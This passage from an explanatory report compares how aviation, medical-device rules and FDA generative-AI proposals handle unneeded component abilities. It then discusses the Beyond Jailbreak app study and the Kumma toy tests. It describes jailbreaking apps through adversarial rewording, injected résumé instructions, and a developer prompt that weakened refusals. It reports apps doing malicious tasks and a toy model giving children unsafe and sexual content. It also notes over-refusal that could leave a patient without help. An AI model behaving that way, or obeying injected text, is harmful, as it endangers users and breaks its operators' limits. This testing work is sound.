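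Processors with several cores make this harder. The cores can run different programs at once, but they often share memory and internal connections. Two programs that never exchange data can still slow each other down by competing for these resources. EASA addressed the problem in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022), and the FAA followed with *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

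The FAA describes *robust partitioning* much as Rushby does. No program may contaminate another's storage or take more than its share of resources, and each must stay within its allotted processor time whether the other cores are busy or idle. A failure in hardware that only one partition uses must not harm the others. Applicants must look for channels through which programs could interfere with each other and verify their remedies, with an exception for some level C systems. According to the text, simulating the chip is less likely to reveal errors than testing the real one in its final configuration.

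The text also describes a *safety net*, which is similar to the safety bag but broader. Its designers assume that part of the system will misbehave, for whatever reason, and provide ways to detect this and recover.

DO-178C removed an ambiguity about how strong a partition has to be. The old edition required developers to ensure that breaches "are prevented or isolated", which could suggest that some breaches were acceptable. The new one requires developers to prevent them. According to the FAA's multi-core guidance, the software that does the partitioning should also meet at least the highest level among the programs it separates, so a barrier between a level A component and a level D one should meet level A.

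Partitions still have to exchange some data. The FAA's comparison of the two editions highlights a new check for programs that receive data from a program at a lower software level. Reviewers have to confirm that the higher-level program can protect itself from erroneous input. Otherwise, even a perfectly separated component could cause harm by sending a bad value through a permitted channel.

### Unused functions in bought chips

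Chips, like software, have functions that a product does not need, and regulators have addressed these more directly for chips than for software. The main US text is the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). Its European counterpart is EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, which the two agencies developed together.

Functions that used to be on separate components now share a single chip, and the buyer can no longer test the connections between them. Applicants have to consider all of a chip's functions, including those they do not intend to use, when deciding whether it counts as complex. The FAA says it is impractical to verify every possible configuration of a complex chip.

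It therefore asks applicants only to record which functions they use, which they do not, how they deactivate the unused ones, and how they control accidental activation. For levels A and B, applicants should also show that the unused functions do not compromise the integrity or availability of the used ones. The FAA recommends deactivating unused functions and verifying the deactivation, but only where the chip offers an effective way to do it.

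Settings can also change by accident. For complex chips at levels A and B, applicants have to provide a remedy in case an unintended change to a critical setting stops the chip from doing its job. This would cover a fault in the setting that keeps an unused function off, if the function could then interfere with the chip's work. Companies that build a purchased, ready-made design block into their own chip should include the deactivation of its unused functions in the chip's requirements so that testers can check it. The multi-core guidance defers to these same hardware rules on unused cores.

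IEC 61508-3, the software part of a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a similar test for reused software. If the component has unwanted functions, the integrator needs evidence that they will not prevent the system from meeting its safety requirements. The integrator can provide this evidence by removing or disabling the functions, or by using a suitable architecture, such as one with partitions or wrappers.

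These tests require the applicant to show only that the unused functions don't interfere with the needed ones, which is easier than proving that every unused function works correctly. The applicant still has to know what the unused functions are, which for a chip means relying on the manufacturer's manuals and lists of known errors.

### Service history as evidence

An integrator may want to count a component's years of successful use in other products as evidence. DO-178C allows this as an alternative method and gives more detail on it than DO-178B did. The applicant has to show that the earlier use is relevant, that there was enough of it, and that somebody reliably collected reports of problems. The standard sets no minimum number of hours.

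Such evidence is more useful at the lower levels because the number of failure-free hours needed rises as the permitted failure rate falls. If a component runs for *T* hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate is about 3/*T*. If 200 units of the Windows NT product had each flown 500 hours a year for three years without a failure, the total would be 300,000 hours and the upper limit would be about one failure in 100,000 hours. The usual target for a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems is around one in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to support in the same way. Krodel judged that a statistical case would probably be suitable only for software whose failure had major or lesser effects.

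The hours must also come from the right version. Krodel found that error databases often mix several releases and configurations, describe the circumstances of failures vaguely, and omit problems that users did not report. Vendors may also have reasons not to publicise bad experiences.

Even good records may contain little evidence about unused functions. DO-178C calls for checking whether any of the code was deactivated during the period the records cover, because hours in which a function was off are no evidence of what it does when it is on. The new product may also use the component differently, as Ariane 5 did with a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. If thousands of offices had used the robot's messaging connector to send email, that would be decent evidence that it delivers messages, but poor evidence about a remote-control feature that none of them had switched on.

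### How much authority the standards have

DO-178C records what experts agreed on and does not measure how much safer each objective makes an aircraft. RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2004 to revise the previous edition. Pothon writes that the industry was satisfied with the balance between effort and confidence, and wanted improvements "without raising the bar". The committee planned to write down the reasons for every objective early enough to help settle arguments about the text, but finished them too late. Pothon also remarks that people have discussed the exact meaning of MC/DC much more than how well it helps to detect errors.

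Airliners have a very good safety record, but backup systems, pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation have all contributed to it, so nobody can tell from the record how much the rules on unneeded code have added. The agreement of people who have built and approved these systems for decades is still valuable evidence, especially where they explain how a method works, because an integrator can then check whether the explanation holds for its own component.

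### What carries over to a learned model

The reasoning behind structural coverage does not hold for a language model. The program that runs the model consists largely of the same few mathematical operations, repeated many times. A single question about a delivery would execute most of that program and, in many models, use nearly all the weights. A tester could therefore report almost complete coverage without learning whether the model can also advise on doses.

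Tracing also fails, because nobody chose any individual weight to satisfy a requirement. An engineer could call every weight unexplained, or trace them all to a single requirement that the robot answer questions, but neither would separate the abilities the robot needs from those it does not. A model that has learned to refuse medical questions also does not contain deactivated code in DO-178C's sense. The refusal comes from the same weights as the ability to answer, so there is no separate mechanism to inspect.

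Restricting functionality can carry over from aviation if the restriction lies outside the model. Engineers can build a porthole wrapper around the robot's record connector with ordinary software, trace its code to requirements, and test that it rejects every command except the permitted lookup. Telling the model not to edit records is more like a company rule against calling a function, except that the model, rather than a programmer, has to follow it. Wrappers that screen a model's text are harder to verify than a connector with one permitted command, so engineers have to run experiments to find out how well they work.

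Independent monitoring requires a definition of the unsafe state. A separate controller can compare a robot's speed with a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output. Advice about medicines has no such limit. The monitor would have to judge the meaning of a sentence, and if the integrator used a second language model for this, both models might make the same mistakes, learned from similar text.

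Partitioning carries over most directly because it does not depend on how the component works inside. The integrator can run the model on a separate computer from the one that controls the brakes, so that a crash or an overload in one leaves the other running. The rule about input from lower-level software is then important. If the model may send the base a destination, the base's software has to check that the robot is allowed to go there.

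## How medical-device makers treat software of unknown origin

Medical-device makers often build on software whose development records they will never see. Their main standard, IEC 62304, sets out what they must do when those records are unavailable. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015.

The standard calls such software SOUP (software of unknown provenance). Operating systems usually count as SOUP, as do free libraries such as Log4j. The maker must work out how the software could cause harm in the particular device, but doesn't have to reconstruct the software's history.

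The amount of work required depends on the software's safety class. Software is class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, class B if the injury would be less serious, and class A if it cannot create an unacceptable risk. Makers choose the class by assuming that the software will fail, but they may take account of protection outside the software, such as a mechanical stop.

### The SOUP duties step by step

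The hospital robot would probably not count as a medical device while it only carried boxes and answered questions about deliveries, but its maker could still apply the SOUP duties to the patient-record connector.

1. State what the device needs from the item. For classes B and C, the maker writes functional and performance requirements. The connector might have to return a patient's ward and bed within two seconds.
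2. State what the item needs in order to run. This also applies to classes B and C, and covers the processor, memory, operating system and other software that the item depends on.
3. Segregate the item where risk requires it. For class C, the maker identifies any separation between parts of the software that safety depends on, and explains how it will keep that separation effective. The standard's example is running the parts on different processors.
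4. Review the item's known faults. For classes B and C, if a failure or unexpected result from the item could contribute to a hazard, the maker reads the supplier's published fault list for the version in use. It then checks whether any of those faults could start a chain of events that ends in harm.
5. Control the version. For every class, the maker records the item's title, its manufacturer and a unique identifier such as a version number. It also plans how to handle patches, upgrades and the end of the supplier's support, and checks each change for new hazards.

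None of these steps requires a list of what else the item can do. By contrast, the FAA's rules for bought chips have applicants record the functions they do not use. Under IEC 62304, the connector's edit function comes up only if somebody thinks of it while analysing the risks, though a careful engineer consulting the manual probably would.

### A second edition that is years away

The IEC has been trying to replace this text for some time. A draft second edition went to a vote around 2020, and iTeh Standards' *Health software* lists the European version of that project as dropped. A new working group produced another draft in 2025 and received almost 1,500 comments on it. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported that the group was about to issue a second committee draft. The institute did not expect a final draft before 2028, so publication might slip to 2029.

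The new edition of IEC 62304, which is still a draft and could change, may not settle how to treat a general model's unneeded abilities. The draft scope posted by the British standards body BSI keeps the SOUP requirements but excludes validation of the "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI software. According to *IEC 62304 Edition 2 medical software changes*, a page by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

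### Word processors and games

In the United States, device makers also work from guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency's reviewers expect to see. *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* dates from 1999, and the FDA last revised it in August 2023. It covers generally available software whose life cycle the device maker cannot claim to control completely.

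For each item, the maker explains what the software is, what computer it needs, how the maker will ensure that users take the right actions, what the software does, how the maker knows it works, and how the maker will keep track of it.

Under the question about users, the FDA also asks how the device is designed to stop software not specified for it from running. The 1999 text gives word processors and games as examples. A maker could rely on the system's design, other preventive measures or labelling, and could keep such programs out by disabling disk drives and modems. The question remains in the 2023 version, which mainly aligned the text with the general software guidance that the FDA (2023) had issued that June.

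The question made sense for a patient monitor that ran on an ordinary office computer, where a nurse might install a game that delayed an alarm. The game was a separate program, so the maker could keep it out and then check that it was absent. A language model's abilities to draft letters and play word games are part of the software the maker specified, so the maker can't keep them out by disabling a drive.

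For devices that could cause death or serious injury, the 1999 guidance also called for assurance that the supplier's development methods were adequate, normally through an audit. If an audit was impossible and the remaining risk was high, the FDA warned that the software might not be appropriate for the device. A small company that rents access to a large developer's closed model would have trouble getting such an audit.

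### Where a general model strains the scheme

The robot's maker could write requirements for the language model as easily as for the connector. For example, it might require the model to recognise a question about a delivery in 95 of 100 test phrasings. But those requirements do not cover doses, symptoms or software, and no manual lists what else the model can do.

Fault lists help even less. A fault is a departure from what the supplier meant the software to do. If a general model gives a patient sound advice about insulin, its supplier has nothing to correct, so the ability will never appear on a fault list, even if it is unwanted in a delivery robot. Similarly, Log4j's lookups were considered a requested feature, not a fault, until late 2021. Fault lists also handle a model's ordinary errors poorly. An entry for the connector might say that version 4.2 drops accents from surnames, and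 an engineer could work out the consequences. A model's supplier can warn that the model sometimes invents facts, but usually can't say which questions will make it do so.

Version control depends on where the model runs. The maker can keep the weights unchanged if they are on its own computers, but if it reaches the model over the internet, the supplier decides when the model changes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of recent FDA thinking, lists refusal behaviour and content policies among the characteristics that an outside model may determine. An update could therefore change what the robot declines to discuss without changing any of its answers about deliveries.

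Segregation holds up best, as partitioning does in aviation.

Some engineers have proposed using the scheme for models anyway. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) considers what would follow from treating machine-learning models from outside suppliers as SOUP, and suggests practical ways to manage the added complexity. The approach is useful because it requires a maker to name the model and version, write down what it needs from the model, and consider each change before accepting it. But the proposal came before today's chatbots, and calling a model SOUP does not produce the missing list of abilities, so a maker could complete the paperwork and still not know whether its robot would discuss chemotherapy.

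### The FDA's 2024 advisory meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. It discussed devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. FDA slides from the meeting listed two difficulties. Open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define the scope of a product's intended use, and *foundation models*, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, are "not under the provenance" of the device maker.

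According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted makers to describe the foundation models a device relies on. The description would cover constraints on the device's inputs and outputs, its known or potential failure modes, and whether its models are "locked" or can change. The committee accepted that makers using an outside supplier's model might struggle to provide some of this evidence, such as rates of invented content and stress-test results.

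The FDA also asked the committee about devices that send queries to consumer AI services that are not themselves medical devices. The committee encouraged makers to find out what is in the foundation model and, where they cannot, to find ways to reduce the resulting uncertainty. It thought a plan for monitoring the device after sale would be especially important when little was known about the model. The committee offered this as advice and did not say how much uncertainty would be too much.

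### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October.

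The FDA's discussion paper starts with a risk grid, which would place each function according to how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Giving general information would usually rank below telling a patient what to do, and acting without supervision would rank highest. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower the ranking. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, adds that the FDA would consider where a conversation could realistically lead.

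A patient might ask a robot sold for a narrow purpose what is in the box, then what the tablets are for, and then whether to take them before lunch. By the third answer, the robot is giving medical instructions, a function its maker never advertised. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs as well as their own product claims when they decide whether a function is a medical device.

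#### Testing the finished device

The FDA proposes to evaluate the final device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". According to the law firm WSGR, test results for the model alone are unlikely to be enough, because the device's performance can also depend on the instructions the maker gives the model, the documents it retrieves, the guardrails around it, the workflow and the user interface.

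A supplier's tests can overstate or understate the risk a model poses in an integrator's product. A model that readily gives dosing advice in those tests may never be able to do so in a product that accepts only a delivery number. Another model may reliably refuse requests for dosing advice in the supplier's tests, but less reliably once an integrator gives it long instructions and hospital documents.

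The range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in full, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Makers would first run the device through standard tests, or benchmarks, covering up to ten elements of competence, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and calculating doses. They would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example through *shadow deployment*, in which the device handles live cases but its outputs do not affect anyone's care. An integrator could also use such a trial to learn what people ask the product when their questions are not scripted.

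#### Keeping to scope

One of the ten elements, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", comes close to directly testing whether unused abilities can be triggered. As Innolitics describes it, testers would try to push the device outside its scope with adversarial prompts, instructions hidden in the material it reads, emotional manipulation, and long conversations that drift off the subject.

A test of whether a device stays within its scope could also fail the device for refusing too much, since otherwise one that declined every request would get a perfect score. Refusing can also harm patients. If a patient tells a hospital delivery robot about chest pain and it replies that it can discuss only deliveries, it has stayed within its scope but left the patient without help. A maker would need to decide in advance which out-of-scope requests the device should simply refuse and which should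 prompt it to call a nurse.

Any person or language model scoring the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model being tested. Even then, a good score would show only that the device stayed within its scope against the attempts the testers made.

Another element would apply to agents and covers whether the device plans within safe limits, detects errors in its tools, and stops for a human check before doing something irreversible. For the delivery robot, saving a change to a patient's record might be such a step, although removing the edit function would be simpler than testing whether the robot stops first.

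#### A confidential file on the model

Device makers who build on someone else's model often lack information that its developer considers secret. The FDA asks whether developers could send that information directly to the agency in a *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application, with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs, in which a gel capsule manufacturer can tell the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company.

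Hall Render lists what a file might contain: the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, supported uses, known limitations, failure modes, results on health-care benchmarks, safety guardrails, and commitments about updates. Several device makers could rely on the same file instead of each repeating the work. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

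The proposal would help the regulator more than the integrator. The FDA would read the file, but the device maker might not, so an engineer deciding which abilities to block could know no more than before. A list of supported uses and known failures is also not a list of abilities. The files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A large model developer may see little reason to take part if medical devices are a small market for it.

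#### Changes made by the supplier

Under IEC 62304, the maker decides when to accept a new version of a SOUP item. With a hosted model, the supplier may decide instead, and the FDA has asked how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible controls ranging from a note in the maker's internal quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

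The *predetermined change control plan* falls between those extremes. The maker describes certain future changes in its original application, along with the tests each must pass, and can then make them without applying again. This suits changes the maker can foresee, but a supplier's next model is hard to describe in advance, especially for a maker that learns about it only when it is publicly announced.

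Another option is to repeat the original benchmarks after each change and compare the scores. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. Such a test would be cheap and could reveal a change in the answers it covers, but it would miss a new ability that none of its questions tested. An integrator would therefore also want to include questions from outside the product's scope. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is also interested in contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes or to keep a particular version available for an agreed time.

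#### Early reactions

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises the sharpest objection, and it applies directly to SOUP. Makers derive their pass marks from *design inputs*, the written requirements for a device, but the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question arguably comes before any discussion of risk or testing. An integrator has the same difficulty with the first SOUP duty. "Answers questions about deliveries" is a requirement, but a tester needs to know whether "is it safe to take these with milk?" counts as a question about deliveries.

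Reactions also differ on whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from the change, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the model in one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The point about versions is sound, but monitoring finds a failure after the device is in use. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

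Someone also has to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening".

Regulators may take years to issue firm rules. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, approving its first change control plans as early as 2020. Makers therefore study devices that have already passed review to learn what reviewers will accept.

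### UpDoc: conversation around a fixed protocol

One such device is UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking, and UpDoc replies with instructions. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under number K253281.

The clearance was a *510(k)*, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. UpDoc's comparison was with d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator that has patients enter data on a keypad. UpDoc does the same job through conversation.

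UpDoc's cloud software consists of a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. Before a patient starts, a clinician enters a treatment plan. The company told the FDA that UpDoc bases its instructions on that plan alone, which leaves little to be decided during the conversation.

| Decision | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Type of insulin, starting dose and maximum dose | The clinician's plan |
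| Target range for blood sugar | A fixed range that comes with the chosen plan |
| Size of a dose change | The plan's rules, with a default limit of 20 percent up or down |
| How often the dose may rise | The clinician, usually every 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin |
| Response to a symptom named in the plan | The plan, which may change the dose or lock the system and send the patient for medical attention |
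| Response to any other symptom | The system always locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |

The last row covers unexpected symptoms. A general model might well produce a plausible explanation for a patient's blurred vision, but UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If the plan does not mention blurred vision, the software stops giving doses and sends the patient to someone who can examine them. The maker therefore had to list only the symptoms that the system may handle.

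This is the SOUP approach applied to a conversational component. The maker specifies the readings and reports it needs from the conversation. It keeps the dosing decision outside the conversational component, however much information about insulin that component has.

The model can still affect the dose through the facts it passes on. Suppose a plan raises the dose when the average of three morning readings is above 130 milligrams per decilitre. A patient reports 115, 120 and 125, which average 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the software transcribes "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes about 132 and the dose goes up, even though the dosing code works correctly. The 20 percent limit reduces the harm from a single mistake, and reading the number back to the patient would catch many such mistakes. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*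 (2026) also concludes that the main risk is the model extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place.

#### What reviewers accepted

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that the agency's reviewers accepted the company's software requirements, test evidence, risk analysis and cybersecurity work, as well as studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The company tested its software under IEC 62304. It did no clinical testing, and the reviewers marked clinical studies "not applicable".

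They also approved a change control plan that allows the company to adjust default settings, add insulin products and dosing features, improve the screens, and accept data in new ways. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

The listed changes do not include replacing a language model. Under the plan, the company must assess whether each unlisted change needs a new application. If a supplier updated a model behind the UpDoc Agent, the company would have to make that assessment, provided it knew about the update.

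#### Whether the cleared device contains a language model

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) links the December clearance to a platform that UpDoc announced in June 2026 and described as the first FDA-cleared platform to include language models that talk to patients. However, in a MedTech Dive article on the August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

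Both statements could be true. For its 2024 meeting, the FDA counted a device as enabled by generative AI only if the AI was integral to the device's output or functionality. The agency may think a model that only collects readings for a dose calculator does not meet that standard. Or the reviewers may have cleared a version without such a model. Innolitics could not tell in June whether the company's announcement referred to the December clearance or a later one. It also notes that UpDoc was publicly linked in 2024 with several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but that the FDA's public record does not identify a model, version or set of instructions.

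The division of work inside UpDoc is also partly inferred. The public documents say that the cloud software, which includes both services, computes the insulin instructions. The names of the services, the fixed protocol and the requirement for deterministic dosing suggest that the Clinical Service does the calculation. Innolitics, drawing partly on UpDoc's patents, describes the same division and calls it a likely design.

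For an integrator, the record is good evidence that reviewers will accept a conversational product when a clinician's plan settles the decisions that could hurt someone. It is poor evidence of how the product handles conversation, because the public documents give no error rate for spoken readings and do not report what the UpDoc Agent does when a patient asks about another medicine, tries to persuade it to allow a larger dose, or wants help with something unrelated, such as a tax return.

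## Measurements and incidents from AI products in use

Anyone with access to a narrow AI product can test it for unused capabilities by asking for something unrelated to its purpose, such as help with a tax return. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a large scale for *Beyond Jailbreak*, collecting data on 807,207 apps built on language models, examining the instructions behind 11,176 of them, and testing 199 of the most popular.

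The apps came from four platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder, and Poe, which offers models from many suppliers. Making an app takes little work. On the GPT Store, a short description can be enough to create one, and one developer had published 8,530 apps there.

### Where an app's abilities end

The developer of a language-model app restricts the model mainly through a *prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's message. The developer may also add tools such as web search.

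Zhang and colleagues call the set of tasks an app can do its *capability space*. The supplier narrows this space by training the model to refuse harmful tasks in any app. The developer narrows it further with rules against tasks outside the app's purpose, even harmless ones.

Ideally, P<sub>M</sub>((a, t) | C), the probability that input *a* gets task *t* done under the developer's constraints *C*, is above zero for tasks in the intended set *T* and zero for all others. Zhang and colleagues define three ways for an app to depart from this:

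- *Capability downgrade*: some input makes the app give a wrong result on a task in *T*.
- *Capability upgrade*: P<sub>M</sub>((a, t) | C) > 0 for some input *a* and some task *t* that belongs to a different kind of app.
- *Capability jailbreak*: for every task *t* outside *T*, including malicious ones, there is an input *a* that makes P<sub>M</sub>((a, t) | C) > 0.

A translation app that can also write a poem has been upgraded. A user who fully jailbroke it could get it to do anything the model can do.

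The researchers tested for downgrades on six open models, not on the apps themselves. They used 2,790 pairs of inputs, with misleading text added to one input in each pair. In one example, a résumé included an instruction to call the candidate the most qualified so far. The added text led to wrong answers in 24 to 36 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. A program that screens résumés doesn't need to follow instructions written in them, so in this example an ability the product didn't need interfered with its intended task.

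### Prompts that set no limits

The 11,176 prompts came from AgentBuilder, where developers can make them public. Zhang and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to count the sentences in each prompt that described what the app should not do. The count was zero for 43.41 percent of the prompts, or about 4,850 apps.

The share with no limit on subject matter is probably higher. In one of the paper's worked examples, the scoring model counted one limitation for a cruise-ticket assistant, an instruction to tell customers when tickets had sold out. That instruction would not stop the assistant from doing a customer's homework. The figure covers only one platform, and developers who publish their prompts may differ from those who keep them private.

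### Testing 199 popular apps

The researchers chose the 50 most popular apps on each platform for the tests and ended up with 199 because some had disappeared. The chosen apps accounted for at least 46 percent of user activity on each platform.

The researchers defined 20 categories of app, including law, shopping and weather, and gave each app tasks from categories other than its own. They took some tasks from the sample questions that apps show new users and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write others. They also asked general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year.

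For malicious tasks, the researchers first asked plainly, then used *adversarial rewording*, rephrasing the request with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They counted an app as refusing only if it refused three times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer completed the task.

| Platform | Apps tested | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Did a malicious task when asked plainly | Did a malicious task after adversarial rewording |
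|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 50 | 49 | 0 | 46 |
| Coze | 50 | 35 | 13 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 199 | 144 | 17 | 178 |

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues combine these results and report that 178 apps, or 89 percent, "can perform tasks from more than 15 scenarios or be malicious". But in their conference slides, 178 is the number of apps that did at least one malicious task after adversarial rewording. The combined total across the four platforms would be at least 181, because on the GPT Store 49 apps did tasks from many categories but only 46 did a malicious task after rewording.

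The headline figure combines results that differ greatly in seriousness. Most of the extra tasks the 144 apps performed were similar to answering a shopping question in an education app. The 178 apps were counted because someone trying to defeat their safeguards succeeded at least once, although the formal definition of a jailbreak covers every task. Only 17 apps, or 9 percent, performed a malicious task when a user simply asked.

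Zhang and colleagues suspected that the developers of those 17 apps had weakened the supplier's safeguards by accident. They tested this on their own apps and found that an instruction such as "do not refuse any user request" could weaken the safeguards. A developer might write such an instruction only to make an app more helpful.

Volunteers checked 300 of the automated judge's verdicts and found 283 (94 percent) correct. Most of the errors involved images, because the judge could process only text and might accept a description of a picture in place of the picture. Such errors matter little for an app that did tasks from 18 categories, but they could matter more when a result depends on a single success. The judge can't often have marked a plain refusal as an answer, because none of the 99 apps on the GPT Store and AgentBuilder did a malicious task when asked plainly, even in three attempts.

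Assigning each app to a single category, based on its developer's description, may have caused more problems. A study helper filed under education might reasonably explain a contract or a weather map, but explaining either would count towards an upgrade. Some of the 144 apps may therefore have been doing what their developers wanted.

#### Tools that came with the platform

Apps on the GPT Store did tasks from more categories than apps on the other platforms, partly because OpenAI gave them web search and an image generator by default. They could make pictures and look up the weather even if their developers hadn't planned for it. On Coze, where developers had to add such tools themselves, only three of the 50 apps could do weather tasks.

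AgentBuilder also added tools by default. Zhang and colleagues found 258 apps there with a Baidu Maps tool, including one for divorce counselling. Judging by their names and descriptions, 117 had no use for a map. Their developers probably forgot to remove the tool or never knew it was there.

An app that can do more is not necessarily easier to misuse. GPT Store apps covered the most categories, but none of them did a malicious task when asked plainly, and 60 percent were vulnerable to only one of the attack prompts. Coze had fewer apps that did tasks from many categories, but 13 of its apps did malicious tasks on request. An integrator that counts only the subjects its products will discuss could easily misjudge which ones are most open to misuse.

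#### Apps that stayed within their limits

Twenty-seven apps did not answer the general questions, and they rarely did tasks from other categories either. Some had a fixed sequence of steps. One gave a ten-question IQ test and would do nothing else. Others accepted or produced only a particular kind of content. For example, one app responded to every message with an image.

A few apps checked the subject of a message before answering it. One travel app, for example, answered only if the message mentioned self-driving tours. Zhang and colleagues found this method less reliable when the model did the checking, because a user could phrase an unrelated request to fit the subject. A fixed sequence of steps worked better because it gave users little chance to make their own requests. That would suit an IQ test, but not a hospital robot that has to understand a nurse's question.

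#### A test of better prompts

To test whether prompts made a difference, the researchers took an unrestricted prompt from one app and a well-designed prompt from another. On each platform, they built one app with the unrestricted prompt and a second with the same prompt plus explicit limits modelled on the well-designed one. They repeated this five times.

The limits reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks the apps did by between 5.3 and 80 percent. One app on AgentBuilder went from doing 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task to doing three. The smallest reduction, 5.3 percent, is about equal to a drop from 19 types to 18. The same wording worked much better on Baidu's model than on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model available on Poe, so an integrator's old prompt may not work as well after it changes its model.

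This is better evidence than a comparison of existing apps, whose developers may differ in many ways besides how they write prompts. But the test is small, and Zhang and colleagues report no figures on whether the added limits also made the apps refuse tasks they were supposed to do.

The apps differ from most commercial products in that they come from marketplaces where almost anyone can publish, and nobody had to show a regulator that they were safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies' internal apps would have similar problems if developers built them in the same way. That is plausible, but they did not test any internal apps. The data are from 2024, and both models and attacks have changed since then.

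### When a surplus ability does harm

If a shop's AI assistant writes a few lines of code for a curious customer, the shop may lose only a cent or two. The same ability becomes expensive if strangers use it all day. If each answer costs the shop two cents, a program that sends 100,000 requests a day would cost it $2,000 a day, even if every answer were harmless.

How dangerous a product is depends on who uses it as well as on what it can do. A general chatbot does no harm by telling adults that people keep knives in the kitchen, since most of them already know. A toy that tells a five-year-old the same thing could endanger the child. The toymaker knows that children will hear the answer, although the supplier of the general model may not.

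### The Kumma teddy bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) describes tests of talking toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The group bought four toys, but one could not stay connected to the internet. One of the three that worked was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o by default, and owners could choose other models through a website. OpenAI told the researchers that it did not allow users under 13 on any of its models.

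Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When it ran on a model from another supplier, Mistral, it also explained step by step how to light a match, though it said that matches were for grown-ups. If a researcher raised a mature subject early in a conversation, Kumma usually gave a little information and tried to change the subject.

The bear's limits failed in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. After a researcher mentioned a sexual practice, the bear described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students unprompted. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

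The other two toys also used commercial language models but did better. Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, usually kept no memory of the previous question, so a conversation had little chance to drift. It still told a researcher where to find matches when its user age was set to five. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, stayed within its limits even in longer conversations. The toymakers' choices probably explain part of the difference, but Miko and Curio did not make clear which models they used, so the effect of those choices cannot be separated from the effect of the model.

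Murray and colleagues call their results a sample because the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question. They also think a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the way the researchers did. The questions about household objects are more worrying, since a small child could easily ask where the matches are.

#### What the companies did

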